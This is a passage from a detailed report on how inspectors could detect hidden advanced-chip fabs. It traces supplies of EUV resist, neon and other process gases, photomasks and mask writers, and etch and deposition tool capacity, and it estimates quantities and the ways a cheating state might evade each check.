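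The reference fab's share of world use is also uncertain. MarketPublishers values the 2025 EUV resist market at about $374 million, and Digital Today gives an average price of about $1,800 a gallon. At that price, world use would be about 65,000 litres a month, and the reference fab's 150 litres would be 0.2% of it.

That total looks too high. At 1 ml per coat, it would supply more than 500 EUV machines running day and night at 170 wafers an hour, the speed Semiconductor Engineering gives. LaPedus cites estimates that ASML can build only 63 in 2026. The price is probably too low. If the true price were five times higher, world use would be a fifth as large, and the reference fab's share would be about 1%.

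In either case, the shipments would be easy to hide. A month's supply of 150 litres would fill about 40 one-gallon bottles, and a plant a tenth the size would need only four. If the reference fab had 100 patterned layers in total, the other 85 would take at least another 850 litres a month of the older grades. The total would be about 12 tonnes of resist a year. Murashige puts Japan's exports to China at 16,000 tonnes a year in the customs category that covers resist and other photographic chemicals. The reference fab's supply would be less than 0.1% of that.

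The quantities of the ingredients are even smaller. If solids make up 2% of the resist's weight, 150 litres contains about 3 kg of them. With the proportions in Galleni and colleagues' model resist, about half a kilogram of that is PAG. A good chemistry laboratory could make this much in a month, though perhaps not with the purity and consistency that a fab needs.

Inspectors therefore have little chance of finding resist by searching trucks or containers. They could use a supplier's records to see who ordered each batch, how much they ordered, and where it went. If inspectors compared those records with the purchases that declared fabs report, a delivery of even four bottles to an unknown address would stand out.

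### Test cycles between supplier and fab

Suppliers of resists for advanced processes work closely with the fabs that buy them. The right formula depends on the fab's light dose, the materials under the resist and the etching that follows, so suppliers have to reformulate their resists for each new generation of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that this takes hundreds of test cycles between supplier and fab. In each cycle, the supplier sends a sample, the fab prints patterns with it, and the two companies study the defects and adjust the formula.

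Chipmakers have good reason to be this careful. Patel reports that a photoresist problem at one TSMC fab in 2019 cost the company $550 million.

Resist tests can leave many traces. JSR sent samples for TSMC from Japan, the United States and Belgium, and round-trip shipping alone took weeks in each test cycle. In 2023, Murashige wrote that Japanese makers had to fly their newest resists abroad for testing because they had no EUV machines at home.

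Through this work, a supplier learns how fine the fab's patterns are, which machines it uses and roughly when it expects to start production. A request to adapt a resist to an unfamiliar process would attract notice, while a few extra bottles on a regular customer's order hardly would. The request would also come earlier, probably long before the first large delivery. This makes co-development a more valuable signature than the resist itself. An agreement could require resist makers to report new development projects and the sites that receive their samples.

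A cheat could avoid much of this contact by copying a process that already works. For example, a company with a declared fab could secretly build a second line with the same machines and process and use the same resist in both. The supplier would see only a larger order. A state could also use a resist that suits its process poorly and accept more failed chips. Co-development is therefore more likely to expose a hidden fab with a new process than a hidden line inside a declared plant.

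Resist makers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since their customers' processes are valuable secrets. They would probably need a legal duty to report, and a guarantee that inspectors would keep the details confidential.

### New plants beside the customers

Resist makers are moving production closer to the fabs. TOK and Shin-Etsu already have plants in Taiwan, where their engineers work alongside TSMC's. In April 2026, JSR set up a joint venture to build its first resist plant there, which could open as early as 2028. JSR's chief executive said local production would remove the need to send wafers out of Taiwan during development. In South Korea, TOK has announced a ¥20 billion resist plant to supply Samsung. TOK also completed a separate materials plant in Pyeongtaek in September 2026, as Cheng (2026) reported in *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*.

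When a resist plant and its customer are in the same country, the finished resist no longer crosses a border, and neither do the samples and test wafers. Customs records show only the imported ingredients, which are harder to link to a particular grade of resist.

This matters most if the host state is the one cheating, because it could order the local staff to supply a hidden fab and falsify the records. The parent company in Japan might still notice that the plant was using more ingredients than its reported sales could explain.

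## Neon, fluorine compounds and other process gases

Chipmaking needs more than 30 gases, according to *The Role of Gases in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Process* (Palmans, 2025). A hidden plant without a large stock would need regular deliveries of most of them. Neon looks like the most promising gas for inspectors to track because about three-quarters of the world's supply goes into lithography lasers, though fabs have learned to use much less neon per chip and can now recycle most of it.

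### What the gases do

Dry etching relies mainly on fluorine compounds. Inside the etch tool, an electric field turns a fluorocarbon gas, such as carbon tetrafluoride, into a plasma of reactive fragments. Fluorine from the plasma binds to silicon in the exposed film and forms a gas, which a pump removes. Chamber cleaning uses similar chemistry. Deposition coats the chamber walls as well as the wafer, and flakes of this residue would ruin later chips. According to SK materials' *Cleaning Gases*, nitrogen trifluoride is used to remove the residue in display and solar-cell plants as well as fabs.

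Deposition gases supply the material for new films. Tungsten hexafluoride reacts with hydrogen on the hot wafer and leaves a layer of tungsten, which connects transistors to the wiring above them. Silane and dichlorosilane supply silicon for films of silicon, silicon oxide and silicon nitride.

In EUV machines, low-pressure hydrogen protects the mirrors from tin scattered by the light source. It reacts with tin that lands on a mirror to form a gas that pumps can remove. Nitrogen is used to flush tools and pipes to keep out air and moisture. Large fabs usually get nitrogen from an air-separation plant next door, so there are no deliveries to count, although the plant's tall column might be visible in satellite images.

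Fabs use helium to cool wafers and carry other gases. Elsner (2018), in *Edelgase*, a report for Germany's mineral resources agency, cites an estimate that one fab uses more than 500,000 cubic metres a year. A fab's helium use can change quickly. *Gigaphoton Develops Helium-Free Laser Purge Process* (2014) reports that each DUV laser used 80,000–160,000 litres a year to keep air out of its optics, until the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton found that nitrogen worked as well.

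The table includes some of the producers that MarketPublishers' *Global Semiconductor Fluorine-Containing Cleaning and Etching Gas Market* lists.

| Gas | Task in a fab | Some producers or sources | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon mixtures | DUV laser light | Purifiers in China, the US and the EU | Medical and industrial lasers |
| Fluorocarbons | Etching | Resonac, Kanto Denka | Displays, refrigeration |
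| Nitrogen trifluoride | Cleaning chambers | SK materials, Hyosung, Peric | Displays, solar cells |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Depositing tungsten | Peric, SK Specialty, Foosung | Few |
| Silane and dichlorosilane | Depositing silicon films | Shin-Etsu and Denka (dichlorosilane) | Displays and solar cells (silane) |
| Hydrogen | Protecting EUV mirrors | Industrial gas companies | Oil refining, fertiliser |
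| Nitrogen | Flushing tools and pipes | Usually a plant on site | Nearly every industry |
| Helium | Cooling wafers | Natural gas fields | Medical scanners, optical fibre |

### Why neon points to DUV and not EUV

A DUV laser sends electrical discharges through a chamber of mixed gas. In an argon fluoride laser, according to R&D World, the discharge joins argon and fluorine into a short-lived molecule, which gives off 193 nm light as it falls apart. Krypton fluoride lasers make 248 nm light in the same way. Neon makes up about 96% of the gas. It hardly takes part in the chemistry, but collisions with neon atoms help the molecules form. Cacouris and Rausa write in *How One Light Source Manufacturer Overcame The 2015 Neon Crisis* that the American laser maker Cymer studied helium as a replacement and found that it made the light source much less efficient.

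EUV machines make their light without neon. A carbon dioxide laser turns droplets of molten tin into a plasma hot enough to emit extreme ultraviolet light. Elsner lists the gases in such a laser as carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium. Inspectors therefore can't learn anything about a fab's EUV layers from its neon purchases.

The reference fab would still need neon for its 85 DUV layers, apart from any coarse ones it exposes with mercury lamps. A plant without EUV might use three DUV exposures for each of the other 15 layers. It would then need 130 DUV exposures per wafer and about 50% more neon than the reference fab.

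### From laser pulses to neon purchases

As a laser fires, its fluorine reacts with the chamber and by-products build up. The control software compensates by injecting small amounts of fresh gas while the laser runs and, less often, by emptying and refilling the chamber. Older lasers needed a refill at least every 100 million pulses, often daily, but newer ones can go more than ten times as long. Injections now account for over 90% of gas use, according to SEMICON Taiwan's *Redefining Resource Efficiency in Lithography*.

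A laser that fires more pulses therefore needs more gas. Elsner reports that an argon fluoride laser uses 60,000–200,000 litres a year and a krypton fluoride laser uses 10,000–50,000 litres. EEJournal's *Cymer introduces new technology to installed argon fluoride light sources* reports that lasers in busy fabs took seven to eight months to fire 30 billion pulses, or about 48 billion a year. At that rate, an argon fluoride laser would use about 1.3–4.2 litres of gas per million pulses. If its lithography machine exposes 150 wafers an hour around the clock, each wafer exposure takes about 37,000 pulses and 0.05–0.15 litres of gas.

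An inspector could use this to estimate exposures from gas:

DUV exposures ≈ litres of gas used ÷ litres per exposure

The estimate is uncertain by a factor of three even before accounting for software changes. When neon ran short in 2015, Cymer rewrote its control software and tested it on more than 40 lasers in a dozen fabs. Cacouris and Rausa report that the new software halved neon use. Cymer then announced a second version that it expected to save up to 75%, according to Laser Focus World's *Cymer second-generation lithography lasers reduce neon consumption* (2015). A 75% saving would let a fab make four times as many exposures with the same amount of neon.

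Recycling weakens the link further. Neon leaves the laser chemically unchanged, so a recycler only has to remove impurities and restore the right mixture. In April 2024, SK hynix announced that it had recovered 72.7% of its neon with the gas company TEMC. SEMICON Taiwan describes a unit by Kanken Techno that serves three argon fluoride lasers in a working fab and recycles more than 90%. Purchases then follow this rule:

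neon bought = neon used × (1 − share recycled)

A fab that recycles 90% of its neon needs to buy only a tenth of what it uses. A cheat could install recyclers at a declared fab and keep buying neon at the old rate, so that its purchases looked normal. If the fab had 50 lasers that each used 100,000 litres a year, it would buy 5 million litres but need only 500,000. The other 4.5 million litres could supply several reference fabs.

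An agreement could close this gap by requiring fabs to declare their recyclers. Recyclers would be hard to hide from the laser makers, since Kanken has sought certification from the two companies that it says make all such lasers. At a declared fab, inspectors could also read the lasers' pulse counts, which the makers already use to schedule maintenance, instead of checking the neon accounts.

### The neon shock of 2022

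Neon makes up only 0.0018% of air, so extracting it is profitable only at very large air-separation plants, most of which supply oxygen to steel mills. The Soviet Union equipped its plants to capture neon and other rare gases. *Chipmakers seek solution to neon gas supply shortage* (Fukuda, 2016) links this to Soviet work on laser weapons. Ukraine inherited much of the industry and became a centre for purifying neon, including crude neon from Russian steel mills.

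DeCarlo and Goodman (2022), in *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, estimate that Ukraine supplied half of the world's neon when Russia invaded in February 2022. CSIS's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacts Gas Markets Critical to Chip Production* gives about 70%. These estimates are shaky because producers publish almost no data. For example, SPIE's *Noble gases and the shock of war* (2023) gives the combined pre-war output of the two main Ukrainian producers, Ingas and Cryoin, as 25,000–35,000 cubic metres a month, or 300–420 million litres a year. Yet Elsner's estimates put world output in 2017 at about 360 million litres of pure neon, or 720 million litres of crude gas. If the Ukrainian figures were for crude gas, the two companies' share would be 42–58%, which fits the estimate of half.

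Prices had started rising before the war. DeCarlo and Goodman calculate that Ukraine's rare gas exports sold for an average of $86 per cubic metre in 2019 and $228 in 2021. China then closed steel mills to clean the air for the Winter Olympics, which cut supply further. According to *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a briefing from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Chinese neon prices quadrupled in the first two months of 2022 and rose tenfold in March. By 11 March, Ingas in besieged Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa had both stopped production.

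Fabs kept running, as the research firm TrendForce had predicted in Assembly Magazine's *Russia-Ukraine Conflict Could Affect Semiconductor Gas Supply Long-Term* (2022), two days before the invasion. Chipmakers had stocks, which media estimates put at anywhere from one to twelve months' supply. Many had also prepared after the shortage that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Some had found suppliers outside Ukraine, China had added capacity, and the gas company Linde had invested in a Texas plant designed to make 40 million litres of neon a year. By 2022, ASML reportedly got only 20% of its neon from Russia and Ukraine. American fabs were more exposed, because Ukraine still supplied nearly all US imports of chip-grade neon.

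Savings from better software also helped, and neon costs so little compared with running a fab that chipmakers could pay more for it. SPIE reports that chipmakers were still adjusting to the disruption a year later, and that TSMC planned to bring some neon production to Taiwan.

The neon shortage showed that a chip industry can lose perhaps half of its supply and keep working. A hidden plant could cut its neon use in the same way, so inspectors can't assume that a drop in deliveries means a drop in production. A shortage would help inspectors, though, if the plant suddenly lost its supplier. New neon sources normally take 3–18 months to qualify, so the plant would have to approach other suppliers while they were watching every order closely.

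### Tungsten and dichlorosilane in 2026

Two disputes between China and Japan in 2026 showed that one country can depend on another for a gas or for the metal needed to make it.

On 6 January, China banned exports to Japan of dual-use items that would strengthen its military (Greenberg Traurig, *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan*, 2026). By April, Japan's tungsten imports from China had fallen to half their 2025 monthly average (Ma, *Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?*, 2026). Tungsten powder accounts for more than 60% of the cost of making tungsten hexafluoride. Global Semi Research (2026) reports that two Japanese producers, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, told customers in April that they would permanently stop making the gas on 1 July. A third, Mitsui Chemicals, had already left the market.

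*日本两厂7月停产在即* (Zhao, 2026) puts the two companies' capacity at 2,000–2,200 tonnes a year, about a quarter of world output. TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026) notes that the price in Chinese customs data tripled in a month to about $150 per kilogram in April, but this was only 28% above the price a year earlier. Ma found market prices of about $250 by June, triple the previous year's.

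*China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) reported in July that tungsten hexafluoride was still available, although qualifying new supply takes 18–24 months. In September, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) reported that the Chinese producer Peric was expanding as memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China added capacity.

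Japan's gas makers, seemingly a strong point for monitoring, depended on powder from China, which mines and refines about 80% of the world's supply. Their exit probably shifts more of the market to Chinese companies, so a hidden fab in China could buy both this gas and its wafers domestically.

China depends on Japan for dichlorosilane. On 7 January, a day after the export ban, China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping investigation at the request of a domestic producer, Tangshan Sanfu. The company argued that Japanese suppliers were selling below a fair price, and the ministry cited a 31% fall in import prices from 2022 to 2024. Japanese products held nearly 72% of the Chinese market over those years, according to TrendForce (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Launches Anti-Dumping Investigation into Japanese Semiconductor Materials Used in Chip Manufacturing* puts their share of imports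 at nearly 81%. These shares imply that Chinese producers supplied about a tenth of the market.

Since 8 September, Chinese importers have had to pay a provisional deposit on Japanese dichlorosilane, which Financial News (2026) puts at 80.8% of the import value for Denka's subsidiary and 99.2% for Shin-Etsu. The investigation was still open when Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026) recorded the duty. Fortune's *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical* (2026) describes Japan as the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that fabs need, so Chinese chipmakers may have to pay nearly double for some time.

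Dichlorosilane is therefore the better signature in China for now, because most buyers there still depend on a few Japanese companies. It will become less useful if the duty succeeds and domestic producers take over the market.

### How much the reference fab would use

The reference fab's neon use depends on how many lasers it needs. With 85 DUV layers, it makes 850,000 DUV exposures a month, which takes about eight lasers running around the clock at 150 wafers an hour each. If half are argon fluoride lasers and half krypton fluoride, Elsner's ranges give 280,000 to 1 million litres of gas a year, 96% of it neon. Fukuda describes neon sold in bottles that hold 6,000 litres of gas.

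| Share recycled | Neon bought per year | Bottles per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270,000–960,000 litres | 45–160 |
| 73% | 73,000–260,000 litres | 12–43 |
| 90% | 27,000–96,000 litres | 5–16 |

Even without recycling, the plant's annual neon use would be less than 0.3% of world output in 2017. At the average Ukrainian export price for 2021, the neon would cost at most about $220,000 a year, so a tenfold price rise would hardly matter to a state that had spent billions on the plant.

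Tungsten hexafluoride use is harder to estimate, because processes differ in how much tungsten they deposit. Suppose each processor wafer gets five tungsten films, each 100 nm thick, and a quarter of the tungsten in the gas ends up in the films. Each film contains about 0.14 grams of tungsten, so the five films take about 4.4 grams of gas. The reference fab would need about 530 kg of the gas a year.

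The world average is much higher, at about 65 grams per wafer, based on Zhao's estimate that world output is 8,000–9,000 tonnes a year and on annual shipments equivalent to about 130 million 300 mm wafers. At that rate, the reference fab would use nearly 8 tonnes a year. Flash memory probably explains much of the difference, since a 200-layer design needs about 200 deposition cycles, so the lower figure is more likely for a plant that makes only processors. Even 8 tonnes would be less than 0.1% of world output.

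### Purity, cylinders and the mix of gases

These quantities are too small to stand out in the total trade of either gas. Purity narrows the search, because makers of signs and lamps don't need chip-grade neon. JRC counts fewer than 20 plants worldwide that purify it, so inspectors would have few suppliers to ask. But DUV lasers need 99.999% pure neon whether they print AI chips or car chips. An order for 99.9999% pure tungsten hexafluoride, which costs more than the 99.999% grade, suggests a demanding process, but it could still be for ordinary memory. A state could also buy a cheaper grade and purify it in secret.

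Tracking cylinders may be more useful. Gas suppliers usually own them and collect the empties, so an agreement could require suppliers to record each cylinder's serial number, destination and return. A cylinder that came back late or from the wrong place would need explaining. Inspectors could also test returned gas. Some fabs send spent laser gas back to suppliers for reprocessing, and it contains impurities such as carbon tetrafluoride that form in use. If a declared fab claimed to have used gas that it had sent to a hidden plant, it would have too little spent gas to return. To hide the shortfall, it would have to bring the hidden plant's cylinders and spent gas back through its own site, which would add regular traffic between the two. These checks would not work for gases delivered by pipe.

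The mix of gases a site buys could reveal more than any single gas. SEMI (2026) tracks 71 specialty gases across chips, compound semiconductors, displays and solar cells. A solar-cell factory has good reason to buy silane and nitrogen trifluoride, but not to also buy argon fluoride laser gas and tungsten hexafluoride. The proportions could also be revealing, because flash memory production needs an unusually large amount of tungsten hexafluoride per exposure, while a processor plant without EUV needs a lot of laser gas.

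Any ordinary fab buys all of these gases, so the purchases are not independent evidence of a hidden fab. If they were independent, four purchases, each four times as likely if a hidden fab exists, would raise an inspector's estimate of the probability that one exists from 2% to about 84%. In a country with dozens of fabs, the full set is hardly stronger evidence than one purchase. The full set would be strong evidence at an address with no declared fab.

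Only someone who sees all the orders can notice the mix of gases. SPIE reports that four companies, including Air Liquide and Linde, hold 80% of the specialty gas market, so a careless cheat might buy several gases from one of them. If the cheat used a different front company for each gas, no supplier would notice anything odd. Inspectors could then find the mix only if the agreement let them combine the suppliers' records by delivery address.

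## Photomasks, mask blanks, pellicles and mask writers

A photomask order shows that somebody is preparing to make a particular chip, but it gives little idea of how many they will make, because one mask can print its pattern on hundreds of thousands of wafers. Mask writers are more useful to monitor, because only two companies make the most advanced kind and mask shops keep records of the jobs each machine runs.

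### From blank to finished mask

A mask starts as a blank, a six-inch square plate of very pure glass coated with thin films. The mask shop spreads resist over the blank and draws the pattern in it with an electron beam. It then develops the resist and etches the film underneath, much as a fab does on a wafer. The lithography machine later shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size when it projects it onto the wafer.

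Next, the shop inspects the plate, since the lithography machine would copy any flaw onto every wafer. A repair tool cuts away stray material or fills in gaps. Most DUV masks then get a pellicle, a thin, clear membrane held a few millimetres above the pattern. Dust that lands on the pellicle is too far out of focus to print.

In a DUV mask, light shines through the glass wherever the etch has removed the film. EUV light can't pass through glass, so an EUV mask has to be a mirror. Its blank carries about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometres thick, with a light-absorbing film on top. The mask reflects light where the shop has etched that film away.

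A flaw buried in the mirror is very hard to repair, but a mask shop can shift the whole pattern slightly so that the absorbing film covers the flaw. *Analyzing EUV Mask Costs* (Lercel and Kasprowicz, 2017) assumed that a shop could work around ten small defects per blank and concluded that an EUV mask would cost at most about three times as much as an advanced DUV mask. The lithography consultant Harry Levinson put the ratio at about six in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key To The Future* (2025).

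EUV light crosses the pellicle on its way to and from the mask, so a pellicle that transmits 90% blocks about a fifth of the light. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, Ezequiel Russell of the memory maker Micron says the company doesn't use EUV pellicles for this reason and cleans its masks more often instead. Levinson thinks a company making 800 mm² processors would probably want them. The reference fab's die is about that size and fills nearly the whole area the machine exposes at once, so one particle on the mask could spoil every chip on every wafer. A mask for smaller chips holds several copies of the die, and the same particle would ruin only one of them.

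### Who supplies the mask shops

Two companies accounted for about 93.7% of global EUV mask blank sales in 2024, according to QYResearch's *EUV光罩基板的全球市場*, which names Japan's HOYA and AGC as the leaders. HOYA's *Review of Operations* says customers may gradually turn to more suppliers. Digital Today reports that Samsung has been evaluating blanks from South Korea's S&S Tech and aimed to start using them in the second quarter of 2026.

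The supply of EUV pellicles is less settled. TSMC makes its own and is converting an old fab to produce more of the membranes. Mitsui Chemicals in Japan plans to sell a carbon-nanotube version based on work by the Belgian research centre imec, according to Optics & Photonics News. Canatu's *EUV pellicles* describes a licence that lets the South Korean company FST mass-produce nanotube membranes.

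Older electron-beam writers draw with a single beam, one shape at a time. A multi-beam writer splits the beam into hundreds of thousands of smaller ones and switches each on or off as the plate moves underneath. The Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication developed the first commercial machine in a consortium with Intel, TSMC and the mask makers DNP and Photronics. JEOL of Japan supplies the platform that holds and moves the plate. NuFlare, also Japanese, released a rival machine in 2022.

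The latest IMS model has 590,000 beams. *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* (Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer, 2026) reports that it writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as the older machines. In 2022, the eBeam Initiative, an industry group, reported that multi-beam machines were writing all production EUV masks. The mask maker Tekscend installed Europe's first multi-beam writer, in Dresden, only in late 2024.

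Inspection with EUV light is the best way to find flaws in an EUV mask, and Lasertec of Japan makes machines that do this. A hidden mask shop might manage with other inspection tools, though it would risk missing some flaws. In *12th eBeam Initiative survey reports semiconductor industry luminaries* (Fujimura and Willis, 2024), industry experts estimated that only 30% of EUV masks were inspected with EUV light in 2023 and expected the share to be 63% in 2026.

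Merchant mask shops sell to any chipmaker, while captive shops belong to one chipmaker and work mainly for it. Tekscend held 37.8% of the merchant market in 2024, according to Envalith. But captive shops make most EUV masks, as Tekscend's chief technology officer, who used to run Samsung's mask development, told Semiconductor Engineering. This makes inspection harder, because a merchant shop outside the cheating state would have independent records of a sale, including an invoice and a delivery address. If a captive shop supplies its owner's hidden fab, the masks never leave the company, so no outside seller has those records.

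### How many masks the reference fab needs

TSMC publishes its mask counts only as ratios between processes, so outsiders have to estimate the actual numbers. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, the industry site SemiWiki and the chip-design software company Cadence have each estimated them for the five-nanometre process.

| Masks per set | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm without EUV |
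|---|---|---|---|
| AnandTech | 90–95 | 75–80 | More than 110 |
| SemiWiki | 78 | 70 | No estimate |
| Cadence | No estimate | About 75 | More than 100 |

Mask makers report similar figures. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey: Optimism Grows for EUV* describes a 2017 survey of ten companies in which the average set for processes between 7 and 11 nm had 76 masks.

A reasonable set for the reference fab is 75 masks, 15 for EUV and 60 for DUV. The earlier resist and neon estimates were based on 100 patterned layers, 85 of them DUV. With 60 DUV layers, the fab would need about 30% less neon and non-EUV resist.

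The plant's operator would also want a spare of each EUV mask. Russell says Micron needs duplicates to keep its lithography machines running while it inspects or cleans the originals. The spares would bring the first order to 90 masks.

Later orders depend on wear. Chen, in *Mask Contamination*, a blog post critical of EUV, cites Micron's assumption that a mask picks up one new particle every 20,000 wafers and has to be cleaned. Tests by Micron and Samsung found damage after about ten cleanings. An EUV mask would then last about 200,000 wafers, and Chen puts the life of a DUV mask at five times that. These figures give the following totals for one design over five years:

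| | Reference fab | Plant a tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Good dies | 19 million | 1.9 million |
| DUV masks | 60 | 60 |
| EUV masks, always keeping a spare | 60 | 30 |
| All masks | 120 | 90 |

The reference fab makes ten times as many chips with only a third more masks, and even a third may be too high. AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update* reports that TSMC expected its EUV masks to last about as long as DUV masks from 2021, although Russell says Micron's EUV masks still do not. If TSMC was right, both plants would need 90 masks.

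Masks can at least give an early warning of chip production. In the 2017 survey, masks for the finest processes took nearly 12 days to make, and the first finished chips come months later. But chipmakers also order masks for test chips that never go into mass production. Searching cargo for masks would be no easier than searching for resist, because 75 bare plates weigh only about 25 kg.

Pellicle use tracks output much more closely. Russell says nanotube pellicles last fewer than 10,000 wafers. The reference fab makes 150,000 EUV exposures a month, so it would need at least 15 of these pellicles a month, and the plant a tenth its size would need one or two. Better pellicles would weaken the signal. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reports TSMC's claim that its own pellicles handle 4.5 times as much output as commercial ones. A cheat could also use no pellicles, as Micron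 does, though with such large dies it would probably lose more chips to dust.

### The writer and its job log

A secret shop for EUV masks would stand idle most of the time, because the reference fab would need about one mask a month. Lercel and Kasprowicz found that when a shop ships fewer than five to seven EUV masks a week, its underused special tools account for the largest part of each mask's cost. A state could pay for this, but borrowing time on a writer in a declared mask shop would be cheaper and less conspicuous.

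Undeclared production would not need to borrow much time on a mask writer. Semiconductor Digest reports that the machine in Dresden takes 7–12 hours to write each mask. At 12 hours each, the reference fab's first 30 EUV masks would take 15 days. Inspectors who only counted mask writers would miss this, so they would need to know how each machine had been used.

Mask shops already keep the necessary records. For its yearly survey, they gave the eBeam Initiative (2018) their average writing times and the amount of data in each layer, which reached 3.2 terabytes. A multi-beam writer takes about as long to write a simple pattern as a complex one, so inspectors could estimate the number of masks from the machine's running time:

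masks written ≈ hours of writing ÷ hours per mask

A mask writer that ran for 6,000 hours at 12 hours per mask should have written about 500 masks. If the shop declared only 470, it would have to explain the other 30, which is as many as the hidden plant needs.

The shop could blame test plates and failed masks. In the 2017 survey, only 64% of EUV masks came out well enough to use. Yields have improved since, but a few dozen rejects a year would still be unremarkable. The agreement could require shops to keep their rejects and match them against deliveries of blanks:

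blanks received = good masks + rejects + test plates + unused blanks

Mask blanks, like wafers, can be counted exactly. Inspectors could confirm with HOYA and AGC how many blanks a mask shop received, so it would be hard for the shop to falsify the number.

A mask shop might also falsify its mask writer's log. To check the log, inspectors could compare it with the manufacturer's service records or put a sealed meter on the machine's power supply. A mask writer at a secret site would also need servicing. In an IMS machine, the chip that switches the beams on and off lasts a little over two and a half years on average, and the state would have to get a replacement from the manufacturer or learn to build one.

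Older electron-beam mask writers are a serious gap in this scheme because they can write most of the masks in any set, and a plant without EUV could avoid multi-beam machines entirely. The eBeam Initiative's 2018 survey found that the older machines took an average of nearly 8.3 hours per mask, so one machine would need about 38 days to write a set of 110. The most complex layers would take longer than average, but a state that needed only one design could wait.

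Purchases of older writers are also less suspicious, because makers of car chips and other ordinary products still need DUV masks and many of their mask shops are replacing worn-out machines. Semiconductor Engineering reports that only 2,789 of the 599,536 masks in the 2019 survey were for EUV, though that share has grown since. Sweden's Mycronic sells new laser writers for the DUV market, and Tekscend installed one in France in 2025, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Tekscend Photomask Installs Europe's First SLX1 Laser Writer* (2025).

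A determined state might even write EUV masks on an older machine. In Fujimura and Willis's survey, 95% of respondents said EUV masks need multi-beam writers, but those respondents work in an industry where months of delay are ruinous. If the older machine took ten times as long, or 120 hours per mask, it could write 15 masks in 75 days. The beam can drift during such long jobs, so many of the masks would probably fail.

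### What inspectors could check without seeing the design

A mask shop receives files containing the chip's complete layout, which a rival could use to copy the chip. Chipmakers would refuse to show these files to foreign inspectors, and would probably never support an agreement that required them to.

Inspectors could learn a good deal from numbers alone. Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey: Mask Complexity To Increase* reports that the first survey of mask makers collected figures from Samsung, China's SMIC and six other companies, and published the average number of masks per set for each process. These competitors evidently thought such counts gave away little. But the survey was voluntary and published only averages, and inspectors would need figures for each mask shop and a way to check them.

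A blurred image of a mask could reveal die size without showing any circuits. Each of the reference fab's masks would show one rectangle of about 130 cm², while a mask for 100 mm² phone chips would show about eight smaller ones. This would help distinguish large AI processors from most other products, but would fail for an AI chip that combined several small dies in one package.

The shop could also give inspectors a hash of each file it wrote. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can recover the design from it. If the shop later wrote a replacement mask from the same file, the hashes would match, and inspectors would know the replacement was a copy of a declared mask. A corrected file would produce a new hash even if the chip had not changed, so the shop would have to declare each revision.

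Matching hashes would not catch a hidden fab that made the same chip as a declared one, because the hidden fab could use masks that the mask shop had recorded as spares. Inspectors would have to count the copies at the declared fab and see each worn-out mask before accepting that it needed replacing. Spare EUV masks are normal, but a second copy of all 60 DUV masks would be harder to explain. A very busy fab might have a good reason for one, since a mask can be in only one machine at a time, but a fab that started 10,000 wafers a month would not, because one DUV machine can expose that many wafers in about three days.

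## Etch and deposition tools as evidence of capacity

An etch or deposition tool can process only a limited number of wafers an hour, so inspectors who know which tools a plant has can estimate the most it could produce, even if it is idle when they visit. Masks are much less useful for estimating output.

### How the tools work

In a plasma etch tool, a rapidly alternating voltage turns low-pressure gas into a plasma containing ions and reactive fragments. The voltage also pulls the ions straight down onto the wafer, so the etch cuts downwards much faster than sideways and leaves nearly vertical walls. A chemical bath would etch in all directions and undercut the pattern. An etch can have up to ten sub-steps, according to *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023), and sensors check pressure, voltage, gas flow and temperature against a recipe.

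In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), gases react on the wafer and a film grows for as long as they flow. This is fast, but the film tends to build up at the mouth of a narrow trench and may seal it before the bottom fills. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) avoids this by letting in one gas at a time. The first gas sticks to the surface until it forms a single layer. The tool pumps out what is left and lets in a second gas, which reacts with that layer. Each cycle adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre on every surface the gases can reach, so the film is very even but grows very slowly.

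Many of these machines are cluster tools, in which robots move wafers between several chambers without breaking the vacuum. *Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) explains that wafers enter through airlocks called load locks, which can themselves limit the tool's speed. Two tools of the same model may have different numbers of chambers, so inspectors would do better to count chambers than tools.

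### Why a plant without EUV needs more of them

The transistors in advanced processors rise from the silicon as thin fins or stacked sheets, and the fab has to carve and coat them on several sides. This already takes more etching and deposition than older, flat transistors did. A plant without EUV needs still more for its extra rounds of patterning. One common method, self-aligned double patterning, has four steps:

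1. The plant prints a row of temporary lines and etches them into a film.
2. An ALD tool coats the tops and sides of the lines evenly.
3. A plasma etch removes the coating from the horizontal surfaces and leaves it on the sides.
4. Another etch removes the temporary lines, so that two thin walls stand where there was one line.

The walls then mask the film below during etching. Repeating the process gives four lines for each one printed. Alternatively, the plant can split the pattern between several photomasks and etch after each exposure.

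Chipmakers know these methods well. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) reports that TSMC and GlobalFoundries planned 7 nm processes that used only DUV. The Next Web (2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chip at 7 nm without EUV.

### From a tool count to wafers per month

For each type of tool, a plant's capacity is:

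wafers per month = tools × wafers per hour × hours running per month ÷ passes per wafer

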